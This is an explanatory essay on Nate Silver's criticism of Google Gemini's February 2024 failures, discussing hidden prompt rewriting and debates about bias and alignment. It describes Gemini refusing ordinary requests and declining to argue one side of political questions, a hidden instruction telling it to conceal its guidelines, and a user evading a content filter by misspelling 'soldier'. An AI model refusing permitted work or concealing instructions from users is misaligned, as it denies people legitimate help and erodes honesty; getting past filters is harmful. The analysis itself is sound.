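# Nate Silver's criticism of Google Gemini in February 2024 and the values companies build into AI

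## What Gemini drew in February 2024 and how Google explained it

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini drew historical people with the wrong race or sex. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got Black and Asian ones, and some who asked for a pope got a woman. People also complained about Gemini's written answers on political subjects, mostly that they leaned left. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature, and published an explanation the next day.

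One critic was Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin. Jewish Business News (2024) reported that he asked Gemini, among other questions, whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done society more harm. He argued on X and then in his newsletter that the chatbot's behavior came from Google's choices rather than a technical accident, and he connected the episode to trust in AI companies and to alignment. Alignment means making an AI system do what the relevant people want. Those people may be the company that builds the system, the person using it or the public, and much of the dispute over Gemini is about whose wishes it should follow.

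### From launch to pause

Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, in posts including *Bard’s latest updates* and, for the Middle East and North Africa, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The company promised free "custom, wide-ranging visuals" from a typed description. The chatbot would pass the request to Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns text into images. Google released the revamped product as Gemini on 8 February, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024).

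Complaints began the next day. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) traces them to a Reddit user who asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got what the user saw as an Indian woman with dyed hair. OpenAI's image model DALL-E drew a white woman for the same prompt. The complaints reached a large audience only on 19 February, when a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist" and attached pictures of supposedly Australian, American, British and German women, most of them women of color.

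Users then asked Gemini to draw people from history, partly for fun. One proposed a game of trying to get it to draw a white man, and posted the pictures of popes it had produced, none of them a white man. Others posted its pictures of a couple in Germany in 1820, a seventeenth-century physicist and soldiers in Oliver Cromwell's army. *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* (Brown, 2024) describes a widely shared set of pictures of Vikings, popes and American founders, none of them white. Some pictures came with captions such as "diverse American revolutionaries" or "diverse soldiers", though the users had not included the word "diverse" in their requests.

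The images of German soldiers came from an X user who had deliberately misspelled "soldier" as "Solidier". According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024), the misspelling got the request past a filter that would otherwise have blocked pictures of Nazis. The user later said that he supported diverse representation and objected only to Google's crude way of doing it.

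Screenshots from people hunting for failures show that a failure can happen but are poor evidence of how often it does. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson reported mixed results from a trial on 21 February. A request for the Founding Fathers returned almost only white men in wigs, but a request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Robertson also drew a distinction that the angrier posts missed. Depicting an American woman as non-white is not inaccurate, and the only question is how a few invented portraits should represent a diverse population. Putting a Black woman in the nineteenth-century Senate, however, is a historical error that hides the discrimination that kept such women out.

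Gemini also refused some requests. Engadget reported that it drew a "glamour shot" of a couple when the user specified Chinese, Jewish or South African people but declined when the user specified white people, citing the risk of "harmful stereotypes". It also refused to draw an American president from the 1800s for Robertson.

Google's first statement, on 21 February, conceded that the tool was "missing the mark" on history but defended the general practice of showing a wide range of people. Jack Krawczyk, who ran the product, wrote that Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the system for historical ones. He called this "part of the alignment process" in a post reproduced in Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). He meant alignment with Google's own intentions,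 revised after users complained. The adjustment did not come fast enough, and the next morning Google paused the generation of all pictures of people.

### How a correction ends up in the picture

An image model learns from an enormous number of captioned pictures and produces something close to the best match for the words of a request. When the request doesn't specify race or sex, the model follows the patterns in its training pictures. Robertson cites a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation in which every image of "a productive person" showed someone white, and almost always a man, while "a person at social services" produced people of color. The skew can also favor women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported that the model tended by default to draw people who were white, young and female. The company had also found that filtering sexual images out of the training data removed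 a disproportionate number of women, which biased the model against drawing them, so it loosened the filter.

A developer can reduce such a skew in several ways. It can buy or commission better training pictures, as Adobe did when it paid photographers to shoot thousands of them, but that is slow and expensive. It can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on chosen examples or people's ratings until its behavior shifts. Or it can leave the image model as it is and change the user's request before the model receives it, which is called prompt rewriting. This is easy in a chatbot, which already writes the final description for the image model. The developer only has to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives a model and that the user normally does not see.

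OpenAI used the method before Google did. In July 2022, according to Ars Technica, OpenAI began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to DALL-E 2 requests without showing them to the user. When it put DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023, it had ChatGPT rewrite requests to describe a more varied set of people. Ars Technica's reporters noticed something similar to the DALL-E 2 additions in Meta's image generator in December 2023.

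There are good reasons for doing this. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, points out that the chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or whom that person expects to see, so offering several different pictures makes it more likely that one will suit. This is especially useful for a product with users all over the world. Without some correction, a request for a doctor or a chief executive also repeatedly returns the stereotype to very many people. Few of Gemini's critics would have objected to seeing a range of people when they asked for pictures of dog walkers.

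The same rule causes trouble when a user requests an illustration of a German soldier in 1943. The chatbot combines the request with an instruction to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so", in the version that users extracted and The Dispatch quoted. The request names no sex or ethnicity, so the instruction applies and the chatbot adds them. It might write "a Black man in German army uniform, 1943, illustration" for one picture and "an Asian woman in German army uniform, 1943, illustration" for the next. (These two wordings are a reconstruction. Google's explanation contains no actual rewritten request.) Imagen 2 then draws the pictures from these descriptions. Econlib (2024) describes one set of four that showed a very young man, an Asian woman, a Black man and a female medic tending what looked like a wounded American.

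On this account, the chatbot follows its instruction and the image model follows its prompt. The fault lies in the instruction, which applies whenever a request leaves out words for race and sex, even if the date and place already imply them.

OpenAI had already warned in the system card that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt", and it described early versions that had added people to scenes where the user wanted none. Its instructions to ChatGPT, which users extracted and The Decoder published, were to vary the people shown but also to make choices "grounded in reality" and keep the intent of the original request. OpenAI also tested ways to improve the rewriting. On an internal scale useful only for comparisons, a retuned system prompt raised the score for well-rewritten requests from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step by another model raised it to as much as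 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the retuned prompt because the second step took time and added complexity. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, guessed in Platformer that the people at Google had lacked the resources to do the job properly in the time available.

Better wording does not remove the problem entirely. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They compiled 756 groups of participants in historical events, used a language model and Wikipedia to label who had taken part, and requested pictures of each group from DALL-E 3 and from Stable Diffusion, an older image model. They could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial categories. One of their scores is the share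 of those categories that a picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. A picture of German soldiers with white, Black and East Asian faces, where only white ones belong, would get five out of seven.

DALL-E 3 averaged 64.9 percent on plain requests. When the researchers added a phrase asking for people "from diverse racial groups", the average dropped to 56.6 percent. The software guesses race from drawn faces, which is imprecise, so the gap between the two scores is more reliable than either score alone. Still, the score on plain requests is low enough to show that the model was often wrong about history even without the added phrase. Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up who had taken part in each event and add that information to the request alongside the diversity phrase. The average rose to 68.6 percent, higher than for plain requests. A developer can apparently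 ask for diversity and keep the history accurate by adding this lookup.

### What Google confirmed and what users inferred

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's explanation of 23 February, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the errors. First, Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcompensated. Second, the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended", and was "over-conservative" in refusing outright some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. He added that a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that, and that Google had never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group.

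Google confirmed that it had set out to make Gemini show a range of people, but said it had not wanted the results. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said much the same in Barcelona a few days later. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes him describing a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was harsher in a memo to staff that Fortune (2024) reported.

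Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting. He used the word "tuned", which could mean fine-tuning, but OpenAI used the same verb for edits to a system prompt. Outsiders inferred that Gemini rewrote prompts. The instruction that The Dispatch quoted came from Gemini itself, and a language model can make up plausible instructions when a user presses it for them. With DALL-E 3, The Decoder found that the model gave the same text every time, even to different accounts, which was evidence that the text was not made up. For Gemini, Ars Technica could say only that the account one user had extracted was consistent with what its reporters knew about how such systems work.

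Other evidence also points to rewriting, however. When a user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, Gemini declined and offered a description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had mentioned neither in the screenshot preserved by Know Your Meme. An earlier part of the conversation might be missing, but the reply is what one would expect if the system had added those words to the user's request. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) requested images of people in medieval England from ImageFX, another Google tool that is built on Imagen 2 but does not go through Gemini. The results were historically plausible. This was an informal trial of a few prompts, but it suggests that the image model could draw the past well enough and that the chatbot caused the problem. The system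 very probably did rewrite users' requests, though the exact wording of its instruction is less certain.

AP called Google's account a "partial explanation", and it does leave things out. Too much caution explains why a model refuses harmless requests, but not why Gemini would draw a Chinese couple and refuse to draw a white one, which requires more caution about one request than the other. Raghavan also closed with a reminder that all language models hallucinate, meaning that they sometimes get things wrong. The diverse soldiers were a different kind of error because, by his own account, they resulted from how Google had tuned the system.

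## Silver's argument that Gemini did what Google told it to do

Silver gave his own explanation on X on 23 February, the same day as Raghavan's. "Gemini is behaving exactly as instructed," he wrote, in a post that Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, reproduced. He called requests for a particular group of people, such as Vikings or National Hockey League players, "the base case, not an edge case". In software, an edge case is an unusual input that even a careful tester might miss, and the base case is the ordinary use the product is built for. He wondered how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved Gemini "despite this incredibly predictable behavior".

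Raghavan had described tuning that overlooked some cases. Silver answered that such cases are common. People seldom ask an image generator for just "a person". They ask for members of a team, trade, nation or period, and many of those groups have a known makeup. No woman has played in a regular-season NHL game, so an instruction to vary people's sex will go wrong on almost any request for NHL players. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, also thought the fault was general, and his *Gemini Has a Problem* lists failures with subjects ranging from popes to the founders of Google. The instruction did not spoil every picture, as Robertson's mostly white Founding Fathers show, but anyone who tried a few dozen such groups before the launch would very probably have noticed the fault.

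"Exactly as instructed" is a less convincing explanation of the refusals. The hidden instruction, as quoted, contains no direction to decline requests for a white couple. Google may have made Gemini this cautious in some other way, such as fine-tuning, but Raghavan said the company had not wanted that.

### The question about Hitler

Two days later Silver turned to Gemini's written answers. Another X user had posted its reply to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?", and Silver asked Gemini the same question. *Nate Silver Slams Google's Gemini for Failing to Say Hitler Was Worse* (Jewish Business News, 2024) reports that Gemini told him there was "no right or wrong answer" and that nobody could say definitively which of the two had affected society more. Silver said that he had replicated the result and that Google needed to shut Gemini down because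 it was "several months away from being ready for prime time". He was asking Google to withdraw Gemini until it worked, a milder demand than the headlines suggested.

Mowshowitz noted in *The Gemini Incident Continues* that Silver's attempt produced the same evasion in different words. This replication made a fluke or a hoax much less likely. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, and a screenshot can leave out earlier messages in which the user steered it towards a silly reply. Google changed the behavior within days. When Mowshowitz asked, Gemini called the comparison deeply offensive and denied that it would ever have answered otherwise. He then showed it Silver's screenshot, and it promised an investigation.

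The answer was absurd, but it is poor evidence of a political slant. Ajit Pai, who led the repeal of American net neutrality rules as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, asked Gemini to compare him with Hitler and got the same uncertain answer. The other people who had held his job got it too, whatever their party. When Mowshowitz asked whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, Gemini called that a complex question as well. It seems to have generally refused to rank or judge anything, which looked worst when one side of the comparison was Hitler.

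Better evidence comes from pairs of matching requests. Mowshowitz complained that Gemini would often argue for one position but decline, or lecture the user, when asked to argue for the opposite one. It would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God. It would help persuade someone not to have children but was at best very reluctant to help persuade someone to have them. Stratechery adds that it would not write a brief in favor of fossil fuels. These examples have the same weakness as the pictures, because people went looking for them, and Gemini did not always refuse the same request. For example, it had declined to write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos but wrote one when Mowshowitz tried. Still, if Gemini were merely cautious, it should have been reluctant to argue either side.

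Silver wrote on X that Gemini had "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". The board is the city's legislature and is well to the left of the American electorate.

### The argument in full

Silver set out his case at length in Silver Bulletin in late February, under the title *Google abandoned "don't be evil" — and Gemini is the result*. When Pichai's memo to staff became public, Silver observed on X that Pichai was now admitting problems with text as well as pictures. He complained that the traditional technology press had accepted Google's "dubious claim that this was just a technical error", and he referred readers to the newsletter for why the claim was "flatly wrong". The steps of the argument, reconstructed here from his posts on X and the newsletter's title rather than from its text, are roughly these:

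1. Gemini's pictures followed from an instruction that Google had given it.
2. The instruction went wrong on ordinary requests, so Google either saw the results before the launch or would have seen them with routine testing.
3. Gemini's written answers leaned consistently towards one unusual set of political views.
4. Google had asked for the public's trust on the ground that its information was unbiased.

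He concludes that the episode came from Google's choices, and that in making them the company gave up a principle it used to hold.

The predictability of the pictures alone would support only a charge of carelessness. The written answers make the charge political, because a company that was merely careless should err in both directions about equally often. Yet there is much less evidence of an instruction for text than for pictures. The instruction that users extracted concerns images of people and doesn't mention fossil fuels, natural rights or the Federal Communications Commission. A language model can pick up a political lean from the text it learns from, or from the people whose ratings shape its behavior, without anyone at the company writing an instruction. That would still be value-loading, meaning that the developer has built preferences about what is good or acceptable into the system,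 on purpose or not, but Gemini would not be "behaving exactly as instructed". Silver's strongest sentence is about Vikings and hockey players, and he needs further evidence to apply it to the chatbot's politics.

### What Google may have intended

Even for the pictures, a predictable result does not show what Google intended. Suppose a newspaper editor tells the picture desk to show a mix of people with every story, and the desk illustrates an article on the German army of 1943 with Black and Asian soldiers. The editor meant to give the instruction, but she did not want that picture and was not trying to change what readers believe about the war. A developer can likewise intend an instruction without intending the resulting output, and can intend an output without hoping to influence what anyone thinks.

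Raghavan's explanation makes it close to certain that Google intended the instruction. The wording that The Dispatch quoted also includes a purpose, to make sure that "all groups are represented equally", and ends by telling Gemini not to reveal the guidelines. It is in the first person, as though the user had written it. The Dispatch found this more aggressive than an ordinary system prompt, which doesn't usually attribute words to the user, and thought it could not rule out deliberate engineering. If the wording is genuine, Google was hiding the change from users, but companies routinely keep their system prompts private, so the secrecy is weak evidence of a political aim.

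It is harder to say whether Google wanted the pictures themselves. *The Gemini Incident Continues* treats predictability much as Silver does, as strong evidence that the result was deliberate, because anyone who adds a request for diversity to every prompt without checking whether it makes sense should be able to guess what will happen. But Mowshowitz declines to say how much was design and how much was ignorance. He points out that Google was rushing to release AI products and that very large companies do make very stupid mistakes. The most notorious pictures also served no political aim, since a person who wants more respectful portrayals of Black people has no reason to want them in German uniforms of 1943. Google probably did want varied faces for doctors and dog walkers, and either did not test historical requests or did not take the results seriously.

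Silver's wording fits this reading. He asked how Gemini had won approval "despite" its predictable behavior, which makes sense only if the behavior was a reason to hold the product back. On 23 February he was accusing Google's management of bad judgment and had not yet said that it wanted Gemini to depict Black Vikings.

The idea that Google meant to persuade users of anything has the least evidence behind it. Fortune reported that critics accused Krawczyk, the product's head, of having a history of politically charged statements. According to Coda Story, more than 86 percent of political donations from Alphabet, Google's parent company, went to Democrats in 2020 and less than 7 percent to Republicans. Such figures reflect the politics of a company's employees but are weak evidence of what they want a chatbot to do to its users. They do suggest why nobody stopped the launch, because an answer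 will look like common sense to its reviewers if almost all of them share its outlook.

Before Gemini's written answers drew attention, Stratechery accused Google of "abject timidity", arguing that it distorted history because it feared bad press. Within a week, after seeing the text examples, Stratechery rejected that explanation. It argued that a timid company does not openly voice controversial opinions, and concluded that Google now felt obliged to tell users what to believe. Stratechery dismissed fear too quickly, because fear can produce a slant if the feared critics are all on one side. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post described how this could happen without any ideology. The reader argued that Google could expect complaints whatever Gemini did. Complaints that it spread prejudice or dangerous advice might lead to regulation, whereas complaints that it was too "woke" would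 fade once Google had quietly fixed it. A company reasoning this way would lean left on purpose without wanting to convert anyone.

Silver doesn't need most of this. To show that "technical error" was a misleading description, he needs only a deliberate instruction and results that Google should have foreseen, and he has both for the pictures. To show that Google abandoned a principle, he must also show that the company let other aims override accuracy when it knew or should have known it was doing so. The pictures support that fairly well, and the written answers support it less well. If the accusation is that Google exploited the public's trust to spread its politics, he would have to show that it intended to persuade people, and nothing in his posts on X shows that.

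### What Google had promised

"Don't be evil", the principle in Silver's title, comes from the letter Google's founders included in the company's 2004 share-offering documents. In the passage, which Stratechery reprints, Larry Page explains the principle as a belief that Google will do better in the long run by doing "good things for the world", even if it gives up some short-term gains. Page adds that people trust Google with important decisions, including medical and financial ones, and that its search results are "unbiased and objective".

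Page was talking about money. In the rest of the sentence, he promises that Google will not accept payment for placing a site in its results, and he compares the arrangement to a newspaper whose advertisers do not influence its articles. Google has mostly kept that promise. According to Stratechery, the company still doesn't sell places in its results, though it has made its advertisements look more and more like them. The letter does not promise political balance.

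"Don't be evil" may even weaken Silver's argument, because it commits Google to doing good, and somebody has to decide what good is. An employee who believed that pictures of all-white doctors harm people could have cited the motto to support the instruction that caused the trouble. Stratechery similarly suggests that some people at Google came to think the company had to fight evil, not just avoid it. Only the words "unbiased and objective" support a complaint about slant.

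Google later made a promise that suits Silver's case better. In 2018, after someone leaked a video of a staff meeting at which executives had expressed dismay at the 2016 election result, Google said it designed its products to be "a trustworthy source of information for everyone, without regard to political viewpoint". Pichai repeated the commitment more briefly in his 2024 memo. According to Fortune, he wrote that the company had "always sought to give users helpful, accurate, and unbiased information" and that this was why people trusted its products. Google still professed the principle, so Silver's charge has to be that its conduct no longer matched it. Pichai largely conceded this about Gemini in February 2024.

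The promise is also harder for a chatbot to keep than for a search engine. A search engine returns a page of links, and the user decides which to believe. As Mowshowitz puts it, someone who searches for an ugly opinion and finds it has asked for it. A chatbot writes a single answer, and people hold the company responsible for it. This helps explain why Gemini refused to give information that appeared at the top of a Google search.

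### Whether a chatbot can be unbiased

Christopher Wylie, who exposed the data firm Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook profiles, thinks the demand for an unbiased chatbot is confused. "You can't have an objective truth on a subjective question," he told Coda Story. He argued that models learn from data, and no data set is neutral about the nature of evil or which political philosophy is correct. The Dispatch makes a similar distinction. It agrees that a model should tell the truth about the ethnicity of America's founders, but says many political questions have no true answer of that kind. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* says that aligning a model's answers with the needs of very different users is a challenge, particularly on divisive political subjects.

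Silver does not address this objection in his posts on X, but it mostly doesn't apply to his examples. Who plays in the NHL is a matter of fact. Whether Hitler did more harm than some jokes on the internet is strictly a value judgment, but almost everyone makes the same one. Wylie's argument shows that no chatbot can be neutral about everything, but that doesn't excuse a chatbot for getting facts about Vikings wrong.

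Silver's remark about San Francisco is more open to criticism. He compares Gemini with an unstated midpoint, presumably the typical American voter, and there is no obvious reason why that person's opinions should be the standard for a product used all over the world. Wylie warned that the problem extends well beyond American party politics. A chatbot tuned to the American center would still seem slanted to many people in Poland or Nigeria.

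Even-handedness is a more practical standard. It means treating matching requests from opposite political sides the same way, and a tester can check it without first deciding who is right. If Gemini writes an essay for a social contract, it should write one of similar quality for natural rights. Mowshowitz suggests another consistent approach, in which the chatbot says it never makes value judgments and offers only relevant considerations, however silly the question. He is not satisfied with this, because declining to say whether Hitler was worse than Musk is also an answer. But once a company lets its chatbot condemn the obvious cases, users will infer something from each case where it doesn't. Even-handedness also requires judgment, because somebody has to decide which requests match. Few people would want equally favorable essays on a round Earth and a flat one.

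### Obedience to the company

If Silver is right about the instruction, the pictures were an unusual kind of alignment failure. Alignment researchers mostly worry that an AI system will do something its developer does not want. On Silver's account, the image tool followed Google's instruction but failed users who had asked for Vikings and got something else. Better control over the model would not have helped those users, because Google would have used it to carry out the same instruction more reliably.

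This reasoning applies whichever way the slant runs. A company with conservative owners could write an equally one-sided instruction, and its users would be no better able to see it. The potential harm depends partly on whether they would notice the slant. Ross Douthat, in a column that The San Juan Daily Star carried, describes two views. The relaxed view is that people would notice and abandon a search engine that behaved like Gemini, which the rest of the internet was already making fun of. The more alarmed view is that Google was caught only because it had been so blatant, and that subtler bias of the same kind runs through the services people use every day. The Gemini episode supports the relaxed view only for crude errors. Anyone can see that a picture of a Viking is wrong, but to find a slant in written answers, users have to ask the opposite question and compare the two replies, which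 very few will do.

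## How Google, commentators and AI researchers responded

Alphabet's shares fell on Monday 26 February, the first trading day after Silver and others had posted Gemini's answer about Hitler and Musk. Racket News put the one-day fall at 4.4 percent, or about $76 billion for a company it valued at $1.73 trillion. Infonomena's *Google's Woke A.I. Fiasco Exposes Deeper Infowarp* reported a fall of 4 percent that day, nearly 6 percent by Wednesday and 8 percent a week later. Mowshowitz reported a fall of only 1.5 percent over five days. These figures cover different periods and may all be right. For both Racket News's and Mowshowitz's figures to be right, the shares must have risen about 3 percent just beforehand, when the pictures were already widespread on X.

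The newsletters that gave the larger figures blamed Gemini, and the timing fits, but a share price can move for many reasons. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not think the incident mattered much. He added that they had also barely reacted to Gemini 1.5, a much stronger model Google announced that month, so they may have been slow to respond to AI news.

Pichai wrote to his staff on the evening of 27 February. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) printed the memo in full, and Google confirmed it. Pichai acknowledged "problematic text and image responses", whereas four days earlier Raghavan had discussed only images. He said that some responses had offended users and shown bias, which was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming,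 in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He did not explain what had caused the failures or who was responsible. Fortune interpreted the memo as saying that Google had betrayed its users' trust, which is a stronger claim than any Pichai made.

Mowshowitz approved of the promises but thought them too vague to hold Google to. He preferred Hassabis's statement on the podcast *Hard Fork* that users should get what they request. That standard is at least specific enough for a developer to know how to handle a distasteful request, and "unbiased" is not.

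Silver wrote on X, "Google is listening, I guess." He suspected that Pichai had realized he must publicly blame Gemini or take the blame himself. He also said that X and the newsletter platform Substack had driven the story "almost entirely", while the traditional technology press had believed Google's technical excuse.

### Did the press believe Google?

Silver was mostly right about where the story came from. Platformer traced it to posts on X and then to Stratechery, an independent newsletter like Silver's own. The press reports of 21 to 23 February largely followed what users had already found.

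Silver was less accurate when he complained that reporters believed Google. His best example is Semafor, whose reporter wrote beneath the memo that the controversy "isn't really about bias" and that Google had made technical errors in fine-tuning. On the day of the pause, Newton also suspected that the absence of white people was "a bug rather than a policy choice". But Newton explained in the same article that the chatbot rewrote requests to diversify the pictures, and Ars Technica put Google's "hidden AI diversity prompts" in its headline.

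In a report that the Anchorage Daily News carried as *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), The Washington Post said that Google had declined to answer its questions. The Post turned to Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, who suggested that Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts "under-the-hood" or favoring pictures with darker skin when choosing which to display. Both would be deliberate interventions. VentureBeat's *Google apologizes for ahistorical and inaccurate Gemini AI images* blamed a rushed launch and Google's repeated failure to make ethics part of its development process.

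Several outlets reported that Google had intervened on purpose. They paid less attention to whether the intervention was political, and some dismissed the complaints, as Gizmodo did in *Google Tells Anti-Woke Babies That Gemini’s Black Vikings Missed The Mark*. But most of this coverage came out before Gemini's answer about Hitler, when there was less evidence of a slant.

Part of the disagreement is about what "technical error" means. If a company deliberately adds a correction and it goes wrong, the company has made both a choice and an error. The Semafor reporter described Gemini as a failed attempt to reduce bias and said nobody at Google had set out to draw Black Vikings. Silver could accept all of that and still object to the word "technical".

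### Replies to Silver and uses of his posts

Direct replies to Silver's newsletter post are scarce. The New York Post's editorial board (2024) excerpted it on 1 March in *Centrist*, a digest of opinion pieces, but added no argument of its own. The excerpts are harsher than his posts on X. Silver called Google's explanations "pretty close to gaslighting" and wrote that altering users' language without telling them "could reasonably be described as promoting disinformation". He wanted Google to withdraw Gemini, account publicly for what had happened and replace or move staff if necessary. If it refused, he thought it should face immediate scrutiny from regulators and shareholders.

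Silver also described the results as "misaligned with the user's original request". If alignment means doing what the user wanted, as he implies, he has a good case about the images of Vikings. His charge of disinformation is weaker, because the word usually implies an intention to deceive. His definition would also cover OpenAI's silent additions to DALL-E 2 requests in 2022, which few people would call disinformation.

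Silver's short posts on X got more attention. *Google CEO Pledged to Use AI to Combat Trumpism*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, cited his call for a shutdown and traced Google's troubles to the 2016 election. It used a well-known forecaster's complaint about an unfinished product to support a much larger accusation. It also described him as being at FiveThirtyEight, which he had left the previous year.

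Thompson quoted three of the posts in Stratechery and argued that they pointed to a problem with Google's culture. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees celebrated finishing Windows Phone 7 by parading mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry. Years of dominance had taught them to assume that computers ran Microsoft software, so they didn't see that they had already lost. Thompson thought Google's monopoly in search had similarly sheltered its staff, until some believed they had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted the company to get rid of employees who were there to pursue a political program, and of the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

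Yet Thompson thought Google and OpenAI had the right to give their models any viewpoint they liked, as long as people had alternatives. That required open-source models, which other people can run and modify. Silver, by contrast, called for regulatory scrutiny. Thompson's approach doesn't require officials to decide which chatbot is fair, but it works only if users notice a slant and care enough to switch. It also produces alternatives far worse than Gemini. Platformer had just reported that Gab, a right-wing platform, had launched 91 chatbots in a month with instructions to deny the Holocaust.

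Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, quoted Silver's line about the San Francisco Board of Supervisors. He described an alarmed view and a relaxed one, and said the choice between them depended on how powerful AI would become. If chatbots remained better search engines and sources of middling essays, he argued, any propaganda in them would get lost among the other rubbish. But the people building them expected to create something "nearly godlike", and the more seriously one took that, the less funny Gemini was. Competition protects users only while they can switch to a comparable system, and Douthat worried about a future in which they might not be able to.

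### Accident or design

Writing in Time, Mitchell agreed with Silver that historical requests were foreseeable, the fact that matters most to his argument. She recommends that developers list the ways people will use and misuse a system and work out what it should do in each case. Gemini needed a way to tell whether a user wanted a historical picture or a diverse one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious, but Google treated all uses the same.

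Mitchell disagreed with Silver that Google's values were bad; she thought they were good but badly applied. In her view, the developers were right to worry about showing too many white people in flattering roles. They probably anticipated that problem because it was an obvious public-relations risk, especially for Google, whose photo software had once labeled Black people as gorillas. Historical inaccuracy had caused no such scandal. She guessed that the employees who were best at foreseeing how people would use the technology had too little power. Mitchell is not a neutral witness, since Google fired her and she was defending her own field. Her account explains why the company foresaw one problem and missed the other, but it is less helpful in explaining the lopsided written answers.

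Other former employees were sure that the cause was political. Several said in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) that diversity policy had come to govern everything at the company, and that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. A former AI researcher there called the model "a reflection of the people who trained it". These accounts are useful evidence about the atmosphere at Google but contain little about how Gemini was built. The most prominent of these former employees, Shaun Maguire, was an investor at Google's venture fund until 2019, and the fund called his claims baseless.

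Block and Reingold also quote Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who told a group of entrepreneurs in March that the company had not "fully understood why it leans left in many cases" and had not intended Gemini to do so. Brin had an obvious motive to say this. But if he was telling the truth, "exactly as instructed" is wrong about Gemini's written answers, because Google did not know which of its choices had produced them.

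Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued on X that Gemini's images should worry people more if Google had not intended them than if it had. He asked readers to set aside the quarrel about wokeness and suppose that Google had never wanted Gemini to draw racially diverse Nazis. In that case, one of the world's most capable AI companies had tried to steer its own product and got something it did not want. A company can stop deliberately pushing its politics when people complain, but if it cannot predict what its instructions will do, the problem gets more serious as its systems become more powerful.

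Wong's argument is weak for the pictures because they were easy to predict. They show only that nobody checked, or that nobody who checked could stop the launch. One of Mowshowitz's readers, drawing on experience of Silicon Valley, said that the managers who decide when to release a product generally don't understand how it works. According to this reader, they can demand changes or release the product, and at Google waiting too long could end a career. Wong's argument is stronger for the written answers, because Brin admitted that Google was still looking for the cause.

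Mowshowitz assumed that both accident and intent were involved. He thought people at Google had not fully realized what the system would produce and had not realized how bad it would look to everyone else. He found no mixture of accident and intent reassuring.

### Whether it had anything to do with dangerous AI

Some people objected that Gemini's pictures were a failure of "AI ethics", the field concerned with matters such as bias in products, and had no bearing on whether a future AI might escape human control and kill people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of that danger, has complained that "alignment" is now also "coopted to mean systems that scold users". If people come to think that safety work is why chatbots lecture them, they may be less willing to support work on preventing disasters.

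Mowshowitz agreed that people were confusing the two subjects and that the confusion was terrible. He still thought the incident was relevant, because a safety technique helps only if a real company uses it properly, and Google had released a product with a glaring fault. He thought any plan for controlling more dangerous systems was bound to fail if it assumed companies wouldn't release products like that.

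Others answered that the fault was easy to fix, and Mowshowitz largely agreed. The chatbot could leave the request alone, ask the language model how often to expect a given group in that setting, and act on the answer. He thought he and one engineer could probably build a version in a day that worked about 99 percent of the time. Google had not used such a simple remedy, which strengthened his point.

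He also noted that a 99 percent success rate is good enough for pictures of Vikings but not for avoiding child sexual abuse material, which an image model must practically never produce. Developers had largely managed that by blocking a wide range of requests, including many harmless ones. This counts somewhat against his pessimism, because it shows that companies can be much more careful when a failure would be a crime rather than an embarrassment. The careless launch of a picture tool is therefore limited evidence of how they would handle a system they believed could kill people. It is better evidence of how they handle dangers they have not recognized, because Google does not seem to have considered historical pictures a risk.

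Mowshowitz also worried about the first-person wording of the hidden instruction. If that wording is genuine, Google was misleading Gemini as well as the user, in a way the model might be able to detect. He thought this made models more deceptive. He accepted Yudkowsky's point that a sufficiently capable AI would work out how to deceive people even without such instructions, but he saw no reason for companies to give it extra practice.

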